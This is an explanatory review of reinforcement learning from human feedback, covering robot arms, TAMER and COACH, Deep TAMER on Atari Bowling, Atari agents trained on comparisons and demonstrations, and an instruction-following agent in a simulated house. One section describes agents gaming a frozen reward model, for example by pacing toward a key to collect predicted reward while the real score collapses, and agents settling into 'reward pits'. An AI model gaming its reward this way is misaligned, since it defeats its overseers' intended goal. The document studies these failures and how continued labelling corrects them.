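Values of 10 and 0 satisfy this equation, but so do 8 and 8. If another clip shows an unmistakable grasp and the judge's answers imply that a grasp is worth 10, hovering must be worth 0. Without such a clip, more labels of the same kind can't show which pair of values is correct. Lang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears in some cases but in others is large enough to permit arbitrarily bad policies. Explicitly modelling the judge's limited view improved results in their proof-of-concept experiments, but the approach requires knowing what the judge believes, which is hard to find out for a real person.

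A simpler option for robotics researchers is to add cameras. On the real arms, the reward model of Torne and colleagues receives images from the robot's wrist as well as from outside. Like the white lines, the wrist images help with hidden positions, but no camera shows how firmly a gripper is holding something.

### Real arms with human corrections

Some of the strongest results for arms come from real robots and a different kind of feedback. In HIL-SERL, the system described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a person corrects the arm while it practises. The operator first steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These are used to train a classifier that uses camera images to reward the arm only when the task is complete. The team adds more examples if the classifier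 classifies failures as successes, the same mistake that the human judges made with the simulated hand. After 20 to 30 demonstrations, the arm practises by itself, and the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse when it has trouble.

The tasks included inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The arms succeeded in all 100 test attempts at almost every task, and in all ten attempts at assembling the whole shelf. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. With 200 demonstrations but without the corrections, success fell to 48% for inserting the memory card and to zero for fitting a car dashboard.

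Luo and colleagues call the arms' speed superhuman, though their main results include no human times. Their system averaged 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 seconds for policies trained by imitation, mostly with as many demonstrations and corrections. Those policies probably inherited some of the operators' slowness, so the result suggests that the arms became faster than the people steering them. Someone inserting the memory card by hand would be harder to beat than someone steering a robot with a desktop controller.

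Two successors from 2026 learn more from each correction by treating it as a preference, since the operator evidently preferred their own action to the one the policy was about to take. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the credit that a successful attempt gives to the poor moves just before a correction. Across five tasks, its method succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and the operator controlled the arm for 32.3% of the practice steps instead of 47.1%. HIL-SERL's near-perfect success rate in earlier work evidently did not carry over to another laboratory's arm and tasks.

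In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) use the preferences only where the operator's action still looks better than the policy's current choice. Their arm pushed a ball to its target in 70% of attempts and moved a sandbag in 68%, compared with 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL. It was slightly slower than HIL-SERL on both tasks, at 6.3 seconds versus 5.5 for the ball and 7.8 versus 7.4 for the sandbag. Both teams compared their arms with other trained arms but not with people.

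## Scoring an agent while it acts, and the game of Bowling

Judging an agent while it acts is easier for a person than correcting a robot arm. In TAMER, the two-key system that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, the agent learns to predict the trainer's "good" and "bad" signals and takes the action it predicts the trainer will rate highest.

The software repeats a short loop:

1. If the person has pressed a key since the last step, the software compares the signal with its prediction for the latest action and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
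2. It predicts the signal for every action available now and takes the one with the highest prediction.

Suppose the model predicts feedback of 0.8 for placing a Tetris piece on the left and 0.3 for placing it on the right. The agent places it on the left, and the person presses "bad", which counts as −1. The error is −1.8, so the prediction for the left falls. Once it drops below 0.3, the agent will try the right in similar positions. Knox and Stone found that this was enough exploration for their tasks. If the person presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because the person may be looking away or satisfied.

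A TAMER agent only maximises the next predicted signal from its trainer and does no planning, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has to estimate the sum of all its later rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer has already looked ahead. For example, someone who presses "bad" after a clumsy placement in Tetris is objecting to the gaps it will cause later. Relying on the trainer's foresight makes learning much simpler, but the agent then depends on that foresight being good.

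In Tetris, TAMER agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by their third game, while Knox and Stone's own attempt with Sarsa, a standard algorithm, reached about 30 after hundreds of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Other researchers' algorithms learned nothing in their first few hundred games but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. In Mountain Car, TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned Sarsa agent for the first five episodes and about as well after that. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

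### Praise that depends on the agent's current skill

TAMER treats a signal as a measurement of how good an action is, which works best if people apply a fixed standard. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people do. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to cross a grid quickly without stepping on the green squares. The workers rated each move on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

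The researchers had scripted the dog's moves, so it was not learning. For two episodes it either walked straight through the green squares, took a detour around them, or took the best route. In the third episode every dog took the detour. People praised or punished the first step of that detour depending on what the dog had done before. The step got an average rating of +9.8 from people who had seen the dog walk through the squares, −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route.

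MacGlashan and colleagues therefore read a signal as an estimate of the advantage, which is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the return from following the current policy from the start. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action's advantage is about +5 if the agent nearly always takes the worst action, but falls to about −5 once the agent nearly always takes the best one. The regret model of Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is similar but compares each action with the best policy, so the dog's detour would never score as an improvement.

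Their algorithm, COACH, doesn't predict signals at all. Each signal changes the policy directly:

change in weights = α × signal × slope of log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives the action and α sets the size of the change. A positive signal makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER as a replacement for the reward and COACH as guidance that acts on the policy's gradient.

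The demonstration used a real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot with a camera, which chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers used COACH to train it in five behaviours, such as following a pink ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simplest behaviours but failed at the two that combined several skills, because it tended to forget earlier lessons. MacGlashan and colleagues traced this to how TAMER interprets a signal. If a trainer presses "good" many times quickly while the robot stays still, the model learns to predict a high value for staying still. A single "good" later on falls below that prediction and lowers it, so the robot may start moving just after being praised for staying still. With COACH, any positive signal strengthens the behaviour.

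This result came from one trainer who knew the algorithm well, and the researchers gave no scores. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with several kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges.

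### Which action a signal refers to

Both methods have to allow for the trainer's reaction time. On the TurtleBot, COACH assumed a fixed delay of 0.2 seconds and spread some credit over earlier actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to neural networks and tested it in Minecraft, needed a delay of just over a second. TAMER instead assumes a range of possible delays and gives each recent action credit equal to the probability that the signal was meant for it.

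Deep TAMER, the 2017 version by Warnell and colleagues, builds this probability into the loss for each pair of a recent action and a signal:

loss = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Here h is the person's signal, Ĥ(s, a) is the model's prediction for the action, and w is the probability that the signal refers to that action. They assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely.

Their test game was Atari Bowling, where the agent acts about 20 times a second, so each step lasts 0.05 seconds. A step inside the 3.8-second window therefore has a weight of 0.05 / 3.8, or 0.013. Suppose a trainer presses "good" 10 seconds into a game:

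| Time | What the agent was doing | Time before the signal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 s | Moving into position | 4.5 s | 0 |
| 7.0 s | Releasing the ball | 3.0 s | 0.013 |
| 8.0 s | Steering the ball | 2.0 s | 0.013 |
| 9.9 s | Waiting after the pins have fallen | 0.1 s | 0 |

The release and the steering both get credit, but so do the other 74 steps in the window, most of which the agent spends waiting for the ball to arrive. Moving into position gets no credit, although it may have determined the result of the throw. The agent can still learn where to stand, because the image at the credited release shows its position.

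Warnell and colleagues also tried the delay distribution from the 2009 TAMER paper, with a peak at about 0.3 seconds. On average, it worked less well for eight trainers than the uniform window did for nine, probably because people waited to see how many pins fell, typically two to four seconds after the throw or the steering. The uniform window gives 53% of its credit to actions more than two seconds old, while the older distribution gives them less than 1%. The right delay distribution therefore depends on when people can see the result of an action as well as how fast they react.

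### Learning from the screen in 15 minutes

Deep TAMER takes the two latest game images (51,200 numbers) as input instead of hand-designed features. About 1,000 key presses are far too few to teach a network to interpret images from scratch.

Warnell and colleagues dealt with this by training the image part of the network in advance, without any feedback, on images from an agent playing at random. An encoder compresses the images to 100 numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the images from them. To keep the rebuilding errors small, the encoder has to preserve what varies from one screen to the next. The encoder then stays fixed, and the feedback trains only a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each action.

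The software also reuses old signals by storing each one in a feedback replay buffer, together with the actions in its window. It updates the model immediately after each new signal and also trains on a random sample from the buffer every ten steps, which adds about 1,800 updates over a 15-minute session. These updates ran in real time on ordinary hardware, whereas the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues needed millions of steps of simulated practice. The 15 minutes do not include the encoder's training.

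### The Bowling experiment

Atari Bowling has four actions: do nothing, move up, move down and bowl. The player picks a position, releases the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. Scoring follows ordinary ten-pin bowling, except that there are no extra balls after the tenth frame, so the maximum is 270.

Nine people each played two games to set a baseline score, then practised giving feedback for ten minutes. The experimenters then reset the agent, and each person trained it for 15 minutes. The average agent passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes and the professional tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents outscored their trainers. A figure caption describes all nine as meeting or exceeding their trainers' performance, so the other three may have roughly matched it.

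Nine more people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same screen images, but those agents learned nothing useful. Two standard algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, also learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Deep TAMER also scored higher than the previous best method for the game, from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), which learns from both recordings of human play and the game score.

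Even with longer training, lasting several days, the standard algorithms of the time learned very little about the game. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists scores of 41.2 for DQN, 69.6 for Double DQN and between 35.1 and 41.8 for versions of A3C. Random play scores 23.1, according to *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Part of the difficulty, as *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) points out, is that the game doesn't award the points for a strike until the end of the next turn. An algorithm that learns from the score has to work out which of two throws earned them, whereas a trainer who sees all ten pins fall presses "good" at once.

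Warnell and colleagues published their agents' scores only as curves. Xiao and colleagues put the average at about 180 and the best at about 200. The table compares these scores with other Bowling results, including later ones from *Observe and Look Further* (2018), *Agent57* (2020) and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which introduced MEME.

| Player | Average score | Learned from |
|---|---|---|
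| Random play | 23 | Nothing |
| A3C | 35–42 | Game score |
| DQN | 41 | Game score |
| Double DQN | 70 | Game score |
| Professional tester | 155 | Two hours' practice |
| Ape-X DQfD | 178 | Game score and demonstrations |
| Deep TAMER | About 180 | 15 minutes of live feedback |
| FRESH | 187 | Game score and feedback on recordings |
| Agent57 | 251 | Game score |
| MuZero | 260 | Game score |
| MEME | 262 | Game score |

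Games start differently from paper to paper, which shifts the scores somewhat. For example, the tester's average is 146.5 in one paper and 160.7 in another.

### How far the result goes

The comparison with the trainers is the weaker of the two human comparisons because each trainer's baseline was only two games played as a beginner. Each trainer then spent 25 minutes watching an agent bowl and judging its throws, which is decent practice, but nobody retested them. Some might have caught up with their agents if they had played again. The gap between the averages is better evidence than the count of six agents out of nine that beat their trainers. If each agent had an even chance of beating its trainer, six or more would do so about a quarter of the time.

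The tester had practised for longer and played more games, so passing that score is a stronger result. But the average agent passed it only at the end of the session, and the individual learning curves are noisy, so the size of the lead depends on when it is measured.

Bowling is also unusually well suited to this method. Only a few decisions matter for each ball, the result is visible within seconds, and no opponent reacts. An agent that has found one good throw can score well by repeating it. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game, because human training sessions are difficult to arrange.

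Human feedback is no longer necessary for a high score at Bowling. Agent57, MuZero and MEME all score above 250 without it. The trainers' feedback made learning faster. MEME needed 200 million frames to reach its result, or about 39 days of continuous play. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Agent57 was still scoring only 34 after a billion frames.

### Why judging was easier than playing

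Warnell and colleagues conclude that feedback has an advantage over demonstrations when a task is hard to perform but easy to criticise. Bowling fits this well because a player has to stop in the right place and curve the ball at the right moment, while a judge only has to watch the pins. A small error in position or timing can ruin the throw. The judge doesn't need to know which position is best, or even that position matters, since the model learns how positions relate to the judge's signals.

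The agent's ability to repeat a good throw probably helps too. A person may not manage the same throw twice, but the agent always takes the action with the highest prediction, so it can reproduce a throw very closely. The agent's performance therefore depends much less on how well the trainer bowls than on how well the trainer recognises a good result. This advantage should shrink in games where good and bad moves look alike until much later.

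### Later experiments with live feedback

The closest follow-up on the full Atari game is the FRESH experiment, though its feedback was not live. An operator watched recordings, slowing them down if necessary, and marked both actions and situations as good or bad. A network learned to predict these marks, and its predictions earned the agent small bonuses on top of the game score. The agents averaged 187 over five runs, 21% more than the tester. Feedback on actions alone worked nearly as well as feedback on both, while feedback on situations alone was not enough. This was the second time that agents trained with human judgements beat the tester, but these agents also used the game score and practised for much longer than 15 minutes. FRESH matched the tester's score in Skiing, another game in which algorithms had done badly.

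*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) tested a modified Deep TAMER with 50 trainers on a simplified version of Bowling. The agent made one decision per roll, which set a starting position, a distance before steering and a direction. After five minutes of feedback, agents trained by the 15 people who scored best on a set of cognitive tests were about 10 points ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning. The study had many more trainers than the 2017 one, but it didn't replicate the comparison with humans, because it compared the agents with other algorithms. The simplified game also awards points after every roll, which removes the delay that had made the original so hard for those algorithms.

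*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a related study with 50 trainers, replaced the key presses with a continuous score. Trainers moved a mouse up and down a scale while they watched, and the software added their scores to the task's own reward. It assumed that the scores lagged the agent's behavior by two seconds in the simplified Bowling and by one second in two maze tasks, finding a treasure and catching a hiding opponent. All the methods did about equally well at Bowling, including those without human feedback. In the mazes, ten minutes of feedback raised the success rate by up to 30% over the same algorithm without feedback, and the modified Deep TAMER did worse than both. The mazes give the agent little guidance until it reaches the target, so feedback from a person who can see whether it is exploring sensibly helps more.

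Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the feedback from those 50 people. They found that similar-looking behaviour often got very different scores at different times, which fits the results with the virtual dog, although inattention could produce the same pattern. They therefore compare scores only with others given at nearly the same time. A five-second window contains ten short clips, which make 45 pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher score counts as preferred, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, which counts as a tie. They then fit a reward model to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the agent keeps training with this model after the person has left.

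With feedback from the 15 people who did best on the cognitive tests, this beat a model that predicted the raw scores on all three tasks. With all 50, it fell slightly behind in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen got their best results by letting all 50 people's reward models vote on each pair. In both mazes, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained on a detailed, expert-written reward. However, the 50 people together gave more than eight hours of attention per maze, compared with ten minutes from a single trainer.

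## Atari games learned from comparisons and demonstrations

Fifteen minutes of live feedback was enough to learn Bowling, but most Atari games take far more practice than a person could watch. Christiano and colleagues ran each Atari agent for 50 million steps, or about 39 days of continuous play. The contractors saw only about five hours of footage from each run, cut into 5,500 pairs of clips.

### Seven games with human labels

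The games were Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. As with the robots, the human-label result for each game comes from a single run, so a small gap in any one game could be due to chance. The results for scripted labels and for ordinary training on the game score are averages of three runs.

In Beam Rider and Pong, 3,300 scripted labels were enough for agents to match or nearly match ordinary training. Agents in Seaquest and Qbert eventually came close, but learned more slowly. In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents improved a good deal but never matched ordinary training. Breakout agents often scored 20, or 50 with enough labels.

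In most games, 5,500 human labels worked as well as the same number of scripted ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels sometimes did worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with others labelling the same run, and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on a few stages of training. The labels were still cheap, at about $36 for five hours of work at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

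The clearest failure was Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, while an agent trained on the same number of scripted labels scored about 13,000. Comparisons of short clips can therefore teach the game if the answers are right, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that people found the clips confusing. A scripted teacher avoids this problem because it reads the points directly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the research, names Breakout as another game in which the method "failed to work at all".

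### Enduro and the value of partial progress

In the driving game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that begins by steering and accelerating at random rarely passes one, so it can learn almost nothing from the score. Scripted labels, which come from the same score, were no more useful, and the agent trained on them scored 0.

In Enduro, human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. If neither clip showed an overtaking move, they could prefer one in which the agent was catching up with the car ahead. Giving credit for steps towards a goal is called reward shaping, and it let the agent trained on human labels beat A3C, the same kind of learner trained on the game score. The agent performed about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm. Leike and colleagues call the result superhuman, although neither the announcement nor the paper gives a human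 score for the game.

The advantage of human labels over scripted ones depended on the learning algorithm. Human labels had helped A3C get past an obstacle, but when Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiment a year later with an agent based on DQN, it got past the obstacle with scripted labels alone and scored about 1,600 points.

Christiano and colleagues also taught an agent to stay level with the other cars in Enduro, the Atari counterpart of the hopper's backflip. They gave the feedback themselves, making about 1,300 comparisons over 4 million frames of play. The agent drove almost exactly alongside other cars for a substantial part of each episode, though changes in the background disrupted this. The evidence is a video. The game's score can't measure success at this task because it rewards overtaking.

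### Copying a player before comparing clips

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time, which makes them a slow way to teach an agent a game. In a game where scoring the first points requires a long series of correct moves, an agent that starts with random play may never produce a clip worth preferring.

Ibarz and colleagues therefore started from recordings of a person playing. Their method has five steps:

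1. **Imitate.** The agent trains on the recordings until it tends to choose the person's actions.
2. **Compare.** The agent plays, the software picks pairs of 1.7-second clips at random, and an annotator labels 500 pairs.
3. **Fit.** The reward model trains on those labels with the same Bradley-Terry formula as in 2017.
4. **Train.** The agent studies the recordings again, now with predicted rewards attached, and then practises for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed.
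5. **Repeat.** The annotator labels clips of the new play, the software updates the reward model, and the agent practises for another 100,000 steps. A full run has 500 of these rounds.

The agent works by estimating the value Q of each possible action and usually taking the highest. Imitation adds a penalty on the recorded moments:

penalty = max over actions a of [Q(a) + m(a)] − Q(person's action)

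Here m is 0 for the person's action and 1 for every other action. Suppose the person moved left, and the agent values left at 2.0 and right at 1.5. The larger of 2.0 + 0 and 1.5 + 1 is 2.5, and subtracting left's value of 2.0 gives a penalty of 0.5, even though the agent already prefers left. The penalty reaches zero only when the agent values left at least 1 higher than right.

The penalty applies throughout training, so it keeps pushing the agent towards the demonstrator's play even when that play is weak. When Ibarz and colleagues phased it out, scores rose in Enduro, where the demonstrator was poor, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depends on the demonstrations.

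The recordings can also produce labels without further human work. In some runs, the software matched each clip from the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the recordings and marked the person's clip as better, which added 1,000 labels. This helped in games that are hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrator set a poor example by never tunnelling behind the wall. *DIP-RL* (2023) applies the same idea to Minecraft, on the reasoning that a person's clip will usually be clearly better than one from an agent early in training, whereas two early agent clips are often both bad.

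### Nine games against the demonstrator

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the 2017 games and dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no recordings. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these are hard to explore. A full run used 6,800 labels, or about nine hours of work at their rate of 750 an hour. Shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels.

Most labels came from a scripted teacher, with three runs per setup. Contractors gave labels only for runs that combined demonstrations and comparisons, and only on the two longest schedules. They answered a batch of questions about every six hours, so a single human-labelled run must have lasted around ten days.

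The table compares the demonstrator's average score with the scores of three kinds of agent. The two that learned from comparisons had 6,800 scripted labels. The agent in the last column had the recordings and the real game score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Scripted labels, no demonstrations | Scripted and automatic labels, demonstrations | Game score, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
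| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | Not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations let the agent reach respectable scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it made no progress without them. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly. Across all the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Comparisons also added a lot to imitation, and about 1,000 were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games.

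The demonstrator still far outscored the agents in several games, with more than 6 times the better agent's score in Qbert, 11 times in Montezuma's Revenge and 74 times in Seaquest. Learning from comparisons explains only part of this gap, since the agent with access to the game score also scored lower than the demonstrator in all three.

In Seaquest, though, that agent did much better than the agents trained on comparisons. The player commands a submarine that must surface for air, which these agents never learned to do. The software hid the end of each game from them and substituted a small penalty, which an agent could outweigh by staying underwater and shooting for longer. Comparisons also convey little about the size of a reward, since a clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 get the same label when compared with a clip worth 10. The agents therefore had little way to learn that bringing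 a full load of divers to the surface is worth far more than shooting another fish. A 2017 OpenAI agent had apparently learned to value oxygen in this game, but that was evidently not enough for a high score.

One conference reviewer of Ibarz and colleagues' paper worried that scripted labels pass the game's own reward to the agent in another form, which would weaken the claim that the method works without that reward. The reviewer thought the proper comparison was with an agent trained on the true reward, which is shown in the last column of the table. Ibarz and colleagues reply that this comparison is uneven because their labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. Even so, agents trained with scripted labels scored higher than those trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye.

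### Why only two games count as superhuman

Ibarz and colleagues claim "strictly superhuman performance" only in Pong and Enduro, but the Breakout scores of 85 and 100 also beat the demonstrator's average of 38 and best score of 79. They don't explain why they left Breakout out. The reason can't be a requirement to win under every condition, since that would also exclude Pong.

The Breakout result was most likely unreliable. Without demonstrations, halving the number of labels cut the score from 100 to 40, barely above the demonstrator's average. Ibarz and colleagues describe the game as especially noisy because scores depend so much on whether an agent discovers tunnelling. By contrast, agents in every setup solved Pong with very few scripted labels.

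In Enduro, the agents averaged between 1,200 and 1,600, well above the demonstrator's best of five games, which was 803. Their scores were still far below the human world record of 9,500 listed in *Learnable Behavior Control*. That paper's own agent, which learned from the game score, reached 14,333.

The Pong margin depends heavily on the person. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists −21 for random play and 15 for the gamer who serves as the usual Atari reference. The agent's 19 is 40 points above random play, while the demonstrator is 13 points above it and the professional tester 36. The human-normalised scores are therefore:

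- against the demonstrator, 100 × 40 / 13 = 308%
- against the professional tester, 100 × 40 / 36 = 111%

The same agent looks three times as good as one experienced player but only slightly better than another. It reaches 95% when measured against the record of 21, which is also the highest possible score.

The demonstrator's average is also an unreliable reference. It comes from three games, with a worst score of −12 and a best of 0. Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a finished game can't be tied, and the recording of the game that scored 0 must have stopped early.

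### Whether the human-labelled agents also won

Every agent score in the table comes from scripted labels. Ibarz and colleagues report the results from human labels in the text and in a bar chart without printed values. In Enduro, the agents beat the demonstrator under every condition, including with the contractors' labels.

The claim that the agent was "strictly superhuman" in Pong is well supported for scripted labels but unproven for the contractors' labels. The agent was superhuman in every condition only in Enduro, so in Pong it must have scored below the demonstrator in at least one. Every scripted setup solved Pong, so any such condition used either pure imitation or human labels. The contractors' labels gave clearly worse results than scripted ones in Pong, and the agent improved significantly when the contractors supplied more labels.

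Human labels were also clearly worse in Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. They were better only in Beam Rider, probably because of shaping. Performance was similar in most of the other games, including Qbert, where human labels had failed the year before. The contractors still tended to miss fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. But over 1,000 steps, the reward model trained on their answers tracked the real score well, and this time the agent could also copy an expert.

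### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model that had already trained one good agent would make the next one easier to train. They froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the reward model's predictions rose dramatically during training while the real game score collapsed.

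These agents had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Labels constrain only the total reward for a clip, so the model can assign reward at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if picking up a key earns points, the model may give part of the credit to the last few steps before the key. An agent can then walk towards the key and back repeatedly, collecting predicted reward without ever taking the key. The error would hardly show over 1,000 steps of normal play, because a normal player walks up to the key only once.

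The remedy for reward hacking was to keep collecting labels during training, as it had been for the endless Pong rallies of 2017. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. With continued labelling, the score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

Another approach is to make the reward model easier to inspect. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) replaces the usual network with a decision tree and tests it on Beam Rider and Breakout. A person could then look for misplaced rewards before an agent exploits them, though Atari agents trained with continued labeling have so far recovered without such inspection.

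### When labellers reward the wrong thing

Continued labelling corrects the reward model's errors, but not when the labels themselves are wrong. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. Their reward model learned the same priority, so it was sometimes worth letting the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. If the 2018 contractors used the 2017 instructions for Breakout, those may have encouraged this priority, since the first instruction is to "hit the ball with the paddle".

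In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a dangerous underground maze, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for dying. The agent responded by becoming passive, which helps it stay alive but earns no points.

Contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues had expected people to be good at this kind of encouragement, and it had worked in Enduro. In the exploration games, however, it created what they call "reward pits", places where the agent collected approval by repeating the same fruitless movement. Encouragement probably worked better in Enduro because catching up with a car quickly leads to overtaking it, so the agent soon discovers the real reward, whereas a promising step in Montezuma's Revenge may be hundreds of moves away from any points.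 Demonstrations gave much more consistent guidance there because they show the whole route.

Ordinary labelling mistakes mattered less. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to scripted labels at similar rates, they made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The reward model allows for 10% of answers being random, but half of random answers are right by chance, so this covers an error rate of only about 5%, the bottom of the contractors' range.

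### Later agents trained on human labels

More recent studies used human labels on several of the same games. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) combines an imperfect written reward with corrections, in which a person names a better action. With 500 human corrections, its Pong agent scored 7.83, compared with −11.26 for an agent that only copied the corrected actions. The score of 7.83 is above that of Ibarz and colleagues' demonstrator and below that of the professional tester. The agent trained with human corrections also learned to hit the ball with a larger part of the paddle, as people do, whereas the scripted labeller tended to hit it with the corner.

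For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) recruited about 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning and collected 2,000 comparisons per game. The workers saw five examples with expert explanations, and the team discarded labels from anyone who did badly on pairs that experts had already judged. A reward model trained on the comparisons then scored fixed recordings of play, and agents learned from those recordings.

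Yuan and colleagues report higher scores with human labels than with scripted ones in all five games they tried, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage was clear in Breakout, where agents scored 33.5 points with human labels and 3.0 with scripted ones, although an agent trained on the real score reached 79.9. In Qbert, agents scored 11,302 with human labels and 8,171 with scripted ones, and the human-label result matched that of training on the real score. These results differ markedly from those of 2017, but these agents learned from recordings and didn't have to discover how to play through a person's answers.

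*OPRIDE* also works from recordings and concentrates on asking better questions. The software trains two networks, V₁ and V₂, to estimate how valuable each clip's behaviour is in the long run. It then looks for the pair of clips A and B with the largest value of

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

Suppose V₁ values clips A and B at 5 and 2, while V₂ values them at 3 and 4. V₁'s value minus V₂'s is 2 for A and −2 for B, so the result is |2 − (−2)| = 4. V₁ ranks A higher and V₂ ranks B higher, so a person's answer will show which network is wrong about the better clip. If V₂ had valued the clips at 3 and 0, the result would be 0. The networks' values would still differ for each clip, but both would rate A better by 3, so a person's answer could not show which network was more accurate.

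Fifteen people with gaming experience each compared 50 pairs per game, for a total of 750 comparisons per game. The table shows the human-labelled results from both studies alongside those of the 2018 demonstrator.

| Game | Demonstrator | Yuan and colleagues, 2,000 human labels | *OPRIDE*, 750 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 38 | 33.5 | 256.7 |
| Enduro | 641 | 191.5 | Not tested |
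| Pong | −8 | 18.6 | 17.8 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 11,302 | 13,535 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | Not tested | 3,478 |

Both Pong agents outscored the demonstrator and the professional tester, who scored 15. This fills the gap that the 2018 paper left for human labels. The Breakout agent that scored 256.7 was also well ahead of both people, including the tester, whose reference score is 30. Neither study tested its agents against human players, so these comparisons are between separate experiments, and part of the agents' skill came from the recordings. The recordings can also limit an agent's performance. In Enduro, Yuan and colleagues' agent scored far below the demonstrator, but even an agent trained on the same recordings with the real game score reached only 196.9.

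## Following instructions in a simulated house

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used human judgements to train an agent to handle requests such as "set a cup down near me". Unlike an Atari game, such a request has no built-in score. People can phrase it in many ways, the cup can end up in many acceptable places, and "near" has no exact definition.

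The experiments took place in the Playhouse, a simulated home that DeepMind built, with several rooms and hundreds of objects that the software rearranges for each session. Two players share the house for five minutes. One, the setter, makes up tasks and questions, and the other, the solver, responds. Each player controls an avatar that can walk around and handle objects, and the two can send each other messages. Setters asked solvers to count the bananas in the pantry, put three red objects in a row, or hit one book with another.

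The agent always plays the solver. It sees the room through its avatar's eyes, reads the messages, and produces both movements and words.

### Imitation first

DeepMind began by recording people in both roles and training the agent to copy the human solvers. Its summary of the project, *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), explains that this phase was necessary because an untrained agent moves at random and talks nonsense, which gives a person almost nothing to judge.

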